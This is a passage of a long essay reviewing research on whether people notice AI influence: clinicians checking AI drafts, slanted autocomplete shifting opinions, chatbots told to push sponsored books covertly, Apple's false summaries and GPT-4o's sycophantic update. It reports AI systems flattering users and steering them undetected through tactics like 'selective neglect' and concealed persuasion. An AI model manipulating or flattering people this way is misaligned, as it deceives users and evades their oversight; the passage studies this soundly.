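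Some evidence suggests that clinicians still check what AI writes for them. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians chose whether to use an AI scribe for each note. They compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary ones and found no significant difference in editing time, so these clinicians weren't simply signing whatever the AI wrote. However, editing time was measured only once a draft existed. An AI draft ought to take longer to check than a clinician's own, because clinicians already know what they wrote themselves, so equal time might mean that they read the AI drafts less thoroughly.

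Health staff have often ignored the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of their AI drafts. The AI also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low uptake in other live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. These staff were hardly complacent, but the worry about complacency applies to drafts that are good enough to send, and use in New York rose from 12% to 20% after the developers improved the model's instructions.

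### When the suggestion is wrong

Editing data can't show how many errors people miss, because nobody has counted the errors that were there to begin with. Experimenters can solve this problem by planting a known number of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

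When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 80% of the time, moderately experienced ones 75% and very experienced ones 55%. When it was right, all three groups were wrong about 20% of the time. These figures show how much a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced radiologists. They don't predict how often patients would be harmed, because a hospital probably wouldn't tolerate the AI's 30% error rate in a real product. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so this kind of reliance evidently doesn't take years of routine use to develop.

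Radiologists do far better when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists looked for errors that the researchers had planted in written reports, such as omissions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists missed about 11% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents missed 20%. Spotting "left" where a report should read "right" is easier than rating a mammogram, so the instruction to look for errors can't account for the whole gap. Still, a doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic is usually trying to finish them and hasn't been told that they contain a mistake.

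Human checking has also had encouraging results in practice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented content). The cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught them, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with its help. Doctors in a trial have more reason than usual to be on guard, but the trial shows that careful oversight is possible.

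Omissions may be harder to spot because, as *For the record* notes, a reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. A doctor was in the room and may remember that the patient mentioned an allergy, but Ruth could only check the summary against the tenant's message, which the summary is meant to save her from reading.

None of this shows that people check less as the months go by. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* comes closest. It counted revisions before and after physicians got an AI writing assistant. The average fell from 1.36 to 1.26, but the difference from a control group was not statistically significant. The study presents the fall as a sign that AI didn't add to the burden of review. If the fall is real, it might equally mean that reviewers were checking less carefully. Distinguishing between these explanations would require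 a count of the errors that remained.

### Hard to miss and easy to forget

AI may not seem to be fading from view to people who have used office software since 2024. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collected 90 examples, from 53 apps and programs, of companies pushing AI features on users. Notion, a program for notes and databases, gave these features nearly a third of a toolbar and opened its AI assistant when users pressed the space bar. Snapchat pinned its assistant above people's conversations with their friends and offered no way to remove it. WhatsApp added Meta AI to the search bar that people had used to find contacts and chats. Apps often gave users who wanted to refuse a feature a "maybe later" button instead of a "no" button.

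Beignon and colleagues found that where users could opt out of having their data used to train a company's AI, the setting was very often hidden among others. On X, opting out took five steps.

Their collection doesn't show how much AI runs unannounced, because they gathered only features that companies labelled or presented as AI. They also took many examples from software they used themselves, and they deliberately give no percentages. But the collection is enough to refute the simple claim that people stop noticing AI as it becomes routine.

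A company can promote an AI feature whose influence goes unnoticed, because it advertises the feature and not each thing the feature produces. Suppose Ruth's mail program first offers her summaries with a bright button, a pop-up and a row of sparkles. She clicks, and from then on a grey line of text appears under each sender's name. A month later she reads these lines the same way she reads the subject lines. The button may still be there to show that the program contains AI, but it doesn't show that the phrase "asks when repairs will start" was the assistant's choice of what mattered in the email.

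Constant promotion of AI features may even make people notice them less. If the same sparkle icon sits beside the search bar, the toolbar and every empty document, people have good reason to ignore it, much as they close cookie banners without reading them. The icon then no longer helps them find the one place where an AI system has made a judgement they ought to check.

Companies also gain more from the button than from marking the output. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that its personal 365 subscription would cost 43% more, and Beignon and colleagues argue that firms use AI features to justify such increases. A firm therefore has a strong reason to make sure customers know the features exist, but much less reason to remind Ruth, once she relies on the summaries, that any of them might have left something out.

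## Can people tell when an assistant is steering them?

Ruth can't tell by introspection whether her assistant changed her reply about the damp wall, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an assistant with a deliberate slant or no assistant, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the assistant. Then they ask people whether they noticed the slant.

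### A writing assistant with an opinion

Much of this work goes back to an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an autocomplete tool that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, grey text appeared, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. For about half of the people with the tool, hidden instructions made the model generate arguments that social media is good for society, and for the rest, arguments that it is bad.

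People who wrote with the tool's favourable version were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical version had an equally large effect in the other direction. People might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, so the researchers also asked them afterwards for their own opinions. Of those who had used the favourable version, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Psychologists would usually call the effects on opinion small. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.22 for the favourable version and 0.19 for the critical one.

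Few people noticed the slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". When the tool took a person's own side, only 10% said no. When it took the other side, 30% did, but more than half still said yes. People were therefore least likely to notice a slant when they already agreed with it. (The researchers worked out each person's own side by asking, at the end, what they had believed beforehand. The tool had slightly shifted even these recollections.)

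The question is a little unfair because it combines two judgments, whether the suggestions were reasonable and whether they were balanced. It is reasonable to suggest that social media helps people keep in touch, even if a long run of such suggestions isn't balanced, but someone who thought so could not answer the two parts separately.

The researchers also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed people's thinking and argument. About 34% of those whose side it took said yes, as did about 20% of the others. The people who said no were not necessarily all mistaken, because a comparison of groups can prove that the tool influenced some people without showing which ones. For example, a gap of ten percentage points could arise if one person in ten changed their answer and nobody else's opinion moved at all. Most of the people who denied being influenced would then be right about their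 opinions.

### Opinions that moved without a keystroke

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the experiment with more topics and better controls in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both of their experiments in some detail.

In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they started. The list was included to test whether people change their minds only because they come across arguments they hadn't considered. If so, reading the list should change opinions as much as using the autocomplete.

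On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure", people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so some of the influence seems to come from encountering an argument while writing. A more mundane possibility is that people skim a list but can hardly avoid reading words that appear at the cursor.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This matters for oversight because people who use none of a tool's suggestions may naturally believe it had no effect on them. Because these people chose to reject every suggestion, they may differ in other ways from the people who wrote alone. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would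 have started out further from the AI's position, which makes it harder to attribute their shift to preexisting differences.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. This addressed another weakness of the earlier work, which had asked people to recall what they used to think. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the tool completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who used the tool shifted towards the AI's side, while people who wrote alone didn't.

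Roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The objections to the 2023 questions also apply here, since an average shift of half a point might mean that most people moved slightly or that a few moved a lot.

The researchers had expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. They warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it, but neither reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, the study's senior researcher, says of these attempts that "nothing helped".

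How far this applies to other warnings depends on how the warning was worded. Science News likens it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is much vaguer than saying a tool favours abolishing the death penalty. Even with an exact warning, though, people wouldn't know how far the tool had shifted their views. The debriefed participants learned of the bias only after writing the essay.

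Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion as people wrote. The experiments also don't show how long the shift lasts, because the researchers surveyed people after a single essay. The effect might wear off within a week or grow over months of daily use. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind current models, which would presumably write more convincing suggestions.

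### How a suggestion redirects a writer

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines why a suggestion might affect someone who rejects it. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just used a slanted autocomplete tool to write about social media. The interviewer played back each person's session, stopped when a suggestion appeared, and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so the logs help to explain that experiment's result but don't independently confirm it.

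Writers usually pause to work out what to say next. With this tool, if they paused for a second or two, a suggestion appeared, and they found it hard not to read it. One participant complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." People began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of what they thought about social media.

That is a much easier test for a sentence to pass. One participant in the study, P15, had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The tool kept suggesting sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, and P15 accepted them because, although they were negative, "they weren't wrong". P15 checked each sentence honestly, but the slant lay in which sentences the tool offered, so checking them one at a time couldn't have revealed it. Ruth has the same difficulty with her summaries. The tenant did ask when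 repairs would start, so that sentence passes her check, but the check can't show her a slant in what the summary includes.

After accepting a suggestion, people often reworded it or added an example from their own lives. By then it felt like their own idea, and it partly was. They also felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. When the interviewer asked one participant whether the AI had influenced the essay, the participant said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

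Rejecting a suggestion doesn't necessarily cancel its effect. One participant, P5, noticed how positive the tool's suggestions were about social media and resolved not to use its sentences. But the suggestions made P5 want to argue against them, so the tool still influenced which points the essay addressed.

Trust could also build quickly. One participant read the first four suggestions in full before accepting them, then started pressing tab without reading to the end. That was fewer than the ten correct ratings that were enough to establish an AI's credibility with radiologists.

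The logs show that, on average, people with the tool accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues used the pauses of people who wrote without the tool to estimate that suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds if people had paused just to think. They infer that people spent at least the remaining 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions.

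They also sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97, which would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) In the text people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%.

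These figures probably overstate the tool's influence, because autocomplete continues what a person has already typed. Someone already writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction, but would have written about it anyway. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical tool devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without a tool, and people with the favourable tool devoted more to global connections.

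### A chatbot that sells books

Shopping gives a clearer test of detection than opinions do, because a product either has a sponsor or it doesn't, while nobody can say exactly which suggestions about an opinion were biased. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be marked as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

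The experiment had five conditions:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the researchers instructed the chatbot to talk people into choosing the sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same instructions, but people read a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
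- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest available when the experiments took place in January and February 2026. The choice of model made no significant difference.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy overall |
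|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first barely affected what people chose, whether they used the search page or the chatbot. Persuasion more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book.

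The last column needs some explanation. After choosing a book, people said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that really were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. The overall figure is therefore roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy. For the persuasion condition,

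0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179.

Overall accuracy was low mainly because few people suspected anything. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was pushing. This supports the premise that people have to notice an influence before they can suspect it, and it suggests that prompting people to look for influence might help a good deal. But their accuracy score counted only the books they named, so someone who correctly named one sponsored book and missed three others got full marks.

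In the two placement conditions, where there was little to see, about one person in ten reported bias. On the search page, the accuracy of those who did was close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some people evidently say yes to a question about bias without having spotted a particular instance.

Some people who reported no bias in this experiment must have been steered, whereas in the opinion experiments most of those who denied being influenced may have been right. Persuasion led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than chat placement did, but only about 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if all 22 were steered, that leaves at least 12 in 100 who chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion and reported no bias. The true number is probably higher, because some of those who noticed bias presumably resisted or would have chosen the same book anyway.

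The transcripts suggest why the steering was hard to notice. In the persuasion condition, the chatbots almost always praised sponsored books and spent an average of 67 more words describing them. But the tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, with no reason for interest. Salvi and colleagues call this "selective neglect". They can't be sure that it caused the choices, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. Still, neglect is harder for a customer to notice than gushing praise, because a dull sentence about a rival book gives no sign that a livelier one was possible.

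### The price of concealment

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 14.6% of people reported bias, not significantly more than in the placement conditions. The chatbot still led many people to sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues consider this combination the most worrying of the five.

However, concealment made the chatbot much less persuasive. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14.3. Concealed persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 5.9, about 40% as much in both cases. To avoid attention, the models wrote less about the sponsored books and treated the others more fairly, which meant dropping some of the tactics associated with successful persuasion.

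This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the strongest steering is also the easiest to notice. But a seller with millions of customers could profit from a weaker push that hardly anybody reports. These researchers also tested only one instruction to be subtle, whereas a company could try many versions and keep the one that sold the most books with the fewest complaints.

Labels raised detection but did not clearly reduce persuasion. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may still have reduced persuasion by a useful amount. The labelled condition also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, which makes the comparison less certain. But most of the chatbot's influence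 clearly remained, since people who saw labels still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people in the chat placement condition.

Surprisingly, only 39.9% of people reported bias after reading a warning about promotion and seeing the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some people may also not have counted promotion as bias if the researchers had told them about it. In that case, more people noticed the promotion than the figure implies, and many of them followed the chatbot's advice anyway.

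Being steered didn't leave people obviously unhappy with their books. They could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each condition, and the differences weren't significant. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but it can't have been very strong, because more than 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

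When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points for search placement. It fell just as far among people who had seen the labels. A few of them evidently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

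### Seeing the product and missing the advertisement

People can also read an advertisement carefully and not realise it is one. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. In some groups, the chatbot's answers included products chosen to match each user's apparent interests. The participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality.

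In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant, whose story mentioned Marvel, thought the reference was simply relevant. Another said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." They knew they were using AI and saw the brand names, but didn't realise somebody had an interest in putting them there. When the advertisements had no label, people who used the version based on GPT-4o rated the answers as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.

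Other groups saw a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each answer that contained an advertisement. About half said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Fewer than 60 people were in these groups. Tang and colleagues also copied the link from existing designs without trying to find the best one, so their result is evidence against small corner links more than against labels in general.

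Some people with more experience of chatbots spotted the advertising at once. One said it was fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". This test works only while such advertising is unusual. If most chatbots recommended products this way, the same person would have nothing to compare the behaviour with, and someone whose first chatbot carried advertisements would never have known anything else.

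### Slants that nobody planted

An everyday assistant is unlikely to be as one-sided as the tools in these experiments. Judges rated complete sentences suggested in the 2023 study and found that 86% took the side the researchers had chosen. An ordinary assistant might lean one way on some topics and the other way on others, without anybody intending it. A weaker slant should influence people less but also be harder to notice, and these experiments can't show how the two balance out. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their participants used the tool once, whereas people use real assistants for months, so even a weak slant might have more time to influence them. People might also have more time to learn the assistant's habits, but nobody in any of these studies used an assistant for long enough to test either possibility.

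Autocomplete resembles an ambient assistant because its suggestions arrive without a request, but participants in those experiments watched the suggestions appear and knew that they came from AI, whereas Ruth's assistant has finished sorting and summarising before she sits down. The placement conditions in the book experiment are the closest match to her sorted inbox. Almost nobody there could identify the promoted books, but the books' position hardly affected what people chose, perhaps because they were choosing for pleasure and could easily look further down the list. Ruth is trying to get through her mail, so being nineteenth in the list may matter more for a message than it would for a book.

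These experiments don't show that people are worse at noticing influence from AI than influence from other people, because none of them included a person doing the same thing, such as a co-writer with strong opinions or a bookseller on commission. The only comparison without an AI system was the search page, where overall detection accuracy was 2.9%. Accuracy was about six times as high with the persuasive chatbot, but the search page had barely changed what people chose.

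## What does a breakdown reveal, and what stays hidden?

One property of infrastructure on Star and Ruhleder's list is that people notice it when it breaks down. A breakdown is an interruption or failure that forces users to pay attention to a system they had relied on without thought. If this were true of ambient assistants, oversight would be easier. It wouldn't matter much that Ruth ignores hers on an ordinary morning, because she would notice it as soon as it went wrong.

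But an assistant can go wrong without breaking down. People usually notice when a service goes offline, makes an absurd mistake or starts behaving differently overnight. They can easily miss a slight bias that has been there since the first day, or a small decline in quality every month, when the assistant still delivers its summaries on time.

### When the whole service stops

On 11 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted email and other office software around the world, including the company's AI assistant, Copilot. More than 450 million people couldn't send or receive email, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). Over the next six days, other faults grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and took down some of Apple's services and an internal network at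 the National Security Agency.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, as saying that the outages had made people "realize how many parts of their lives they've handed over to these systems". This fits Star and Ruhleder's claim that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down.

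Many people suspected that AI or a cyberattack was to blame. McMillan reports that one woman asked a friend, the head of information security at Salesforce, whether she needed to change all her passwords. But Microsoft traced its outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun rolling out over the summer, and said AI had not caused it. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or any link between the outages.

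The suspicion had some basis. AI had recently helped to find security holes in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations were rushing to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some of the NSA's systems had failed to come back up because of this patching. But finding a flaw in old software is very different from crashing a network, and nobody looking at an inbox that had stopped working could have told which had happened, or whether AI was involved at all.

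An outage can show people that they depend on a system without showing them what is wrong with it. If Ruth's mail had gone down that day, she would have learned how much she depended on it, but not why the assistant had ranked a message about a damp bedroom nineteenth. Once the service was back, the assistant would have ranked the message the same way.

### Apple's false headlines

A conspicuous error is more informative, because people can see what the system got wrong. In late 2024, Apple introduced a feature that condensed a stack of iPhone notifications into a line or two. It reached British English that December, according to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*. The same month, it turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom American prosecutors had charged with murdering an insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024),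 a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that the journalist Ken Schwencke had caught another error, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested".

People noticed these errors quickly, but Apple took about a month to act on them. The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* notes that until then the only sign had been a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text. Critics thought a clearer label was not enough, and the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month. According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to bring them back in italics, with a warning about errors and an easier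 way to turn them off for individual apps.

These errors were unusually easy to catch because they were startling claims about famous people that anyone could check against the news. The BBC also knew its real headline, and had a strong motive to complain because the false one appeared under its name. Summaries of private messages went wrong too, sometimes with unintentionally funny results according to heise online, but Apple's suspension didn't cover them. A person whose text message is summarized wrongly may never find out, and lacks the BBC's means to press a complaint.

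Ruth's summary, "Tenant asks when repairs will start", wouldn't have startled anyone. It was true, and the tenant, the only person who knew what it left out, never saw it.

### The update that flattered everyone

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of AI chatbots, reports that many users found the sycophancy so excessive that they called the model unusable. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

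OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Willison (2025) compared the account to a good postmortem of an outage, though the fault was in an AI's personality.

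OpenAI's best guess was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice much difference.

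The trial users' approval is worrying because it means feedback from the people affected was misleading. The public may have caught the problem because the change was large and sudden, and because so many people were there to notice it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so even a small proportion of them could produce many complaints. Neither advantage would help much with milder flattery that had been there all along. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and going back to the earlier version removed only what the update had added.

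### The model people wanted back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One person who used it as a creative partner called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Others were angry mainly because nobody had given them a choice.

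OpenAI learned from the protest that some customers needed time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It gave about two weeks' notice before finally retiring the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says the feedback also led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, so the protesters were hardly typical, but they were persistent. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026.

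Some users could describe precisely what they had lost. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users responded to new models, paraphrases one who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction. According to this user, GPT-4o had picked up symbolism and irony without prompting, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't.

The more common complaint, that the newer models had lost their empathy, is harder to confirm. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, put GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times each. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies on scales from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at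 avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

Keeman and Keeman's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August. They also instructed every model to "be warm", which could easily have hidden a difference in how warm the models are by default. The judge may also have measured something different from the empathy that users missed.

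But their result on crises matters even if the users were right about warmth. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the danger in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Most people would not have seen this weakness because they never had that conversation. Those who did might have found GPT-4o comforting while it missed the danger they were in. People learned from GPT-4o's removal how much they valued it, but not that it could miss signs of danger.

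### Why a bias causes no breakdown

A system usually attracts attention when it stops someone from finishing a task or contradicts something they know. A biased assistant needn't do either. Ruth sent her reply about the damp wall without trouble, and nothing in the summary contradicted what she knew.

Ruth also has nothing to compare the assistant with. Users of GPT-4o could remember how it had behaved the week before, but if Ruth's assistant has always put long messages near the bottom of the list, she has never seen it do anything else. A gradual decline is nearly as hard to notice. Suppose the assistant leaves an important detail out of 2 in every 100 summaries in January, and the number rises by one each month. By December the number is 13, but even if Ruth checked every summary, each month she would see only one more omission per hundred than the month before.

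If the harm is serious enough, someone will probably notice it eventually, for instance when a surveyor finds mould that a tenant reported months ago. But that breakdown happens in the tenant's home, not in Ruth's inbox, and she is more likely to blame the backlog than the assistant.

Users can also fail to notice that a different model is answering them. Wu recounts that in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI had announced such routing earlier that month. But replies from different models look much the same, so users have to guess from changes in the content.

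### Taking the AI away on purpose

If silent failures don't cause breakdowns, researchers could cause them deliberately. The psychologist Riva (2025) proposes this as a research method in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*. He argues that search engines, recommendation systems and language models have become "cognitive infrastructure", which filters information before people start thinking about it. He also says they have "adaptive invisibility", meaning they become harder to notice the better they fit into the way someone works.

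Riva suggests experiments in which people would work in an apparently neutral setting while AI filtered, summarised or ranked information in the background. Once participants were used to the setting, researchers would alter or remove the AI and watch for changes in performance, attention and strategy. Riva also suggests treating real product updates as naturally occurring breakdowns, which would make the GPT-4o episodes useful data.

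His paper contains no data or participants, and he illustrates his claims with invented characters, such as a mayor whose online forum comes to favour emotional soundbites. The paper therefore gives reasons to run such experiments but no evidence of what they would find.

A drop in performance after the AI is gone would also be ambiguous. Most people get slower at long division when somebody takes away their calculator, but the calculator may not have made them any worse at it. To tell the difference, researchers need three measurements: performance before anyone had the AI (*B*), performance with it (*A*), and performance once it is gone (*W*). Then

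dependence on the AI = *A* − *W*

loss of skill = *B* − *W*.

Someone with a very good calculator could have a large *A* − *W* and a *B* − *W* of zero.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) withdrew AI from people who were used to it, but took none of these measurements. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go four working days without language models and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one.

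The participants soon discovered how much they had been relying on AI. They underestimated how long tasks would take without it. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". They postponed work, gave up on some tasks, and accepted lower standards in their writing. But some found that asking a colleague helped more than asking a chatbot, and several felt the work was more their own.

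This is good evidence that an interruption makes people notice their dependence, but it doesn't reliably show how dependent they are. Oh and colleagues chose people who already scored as dependent and relied on their own accounts of their skills. The study may also have missed some of the most dependent people. One participant said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT.

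The diaries contain much less about whether AI had been steering anyone. Participants did say they tended to accept its output without working through each step, and its reasoning sometimes departed from what they had meant. But four days without AI gave them no way to tell which of their earlier conclusions it had changed.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Medicine has the most direct evidence on lost skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced such a system in a trial that automatically switched it on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the days without AI to test whether the doctors' skill had changed. Each of the 19 doctors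 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

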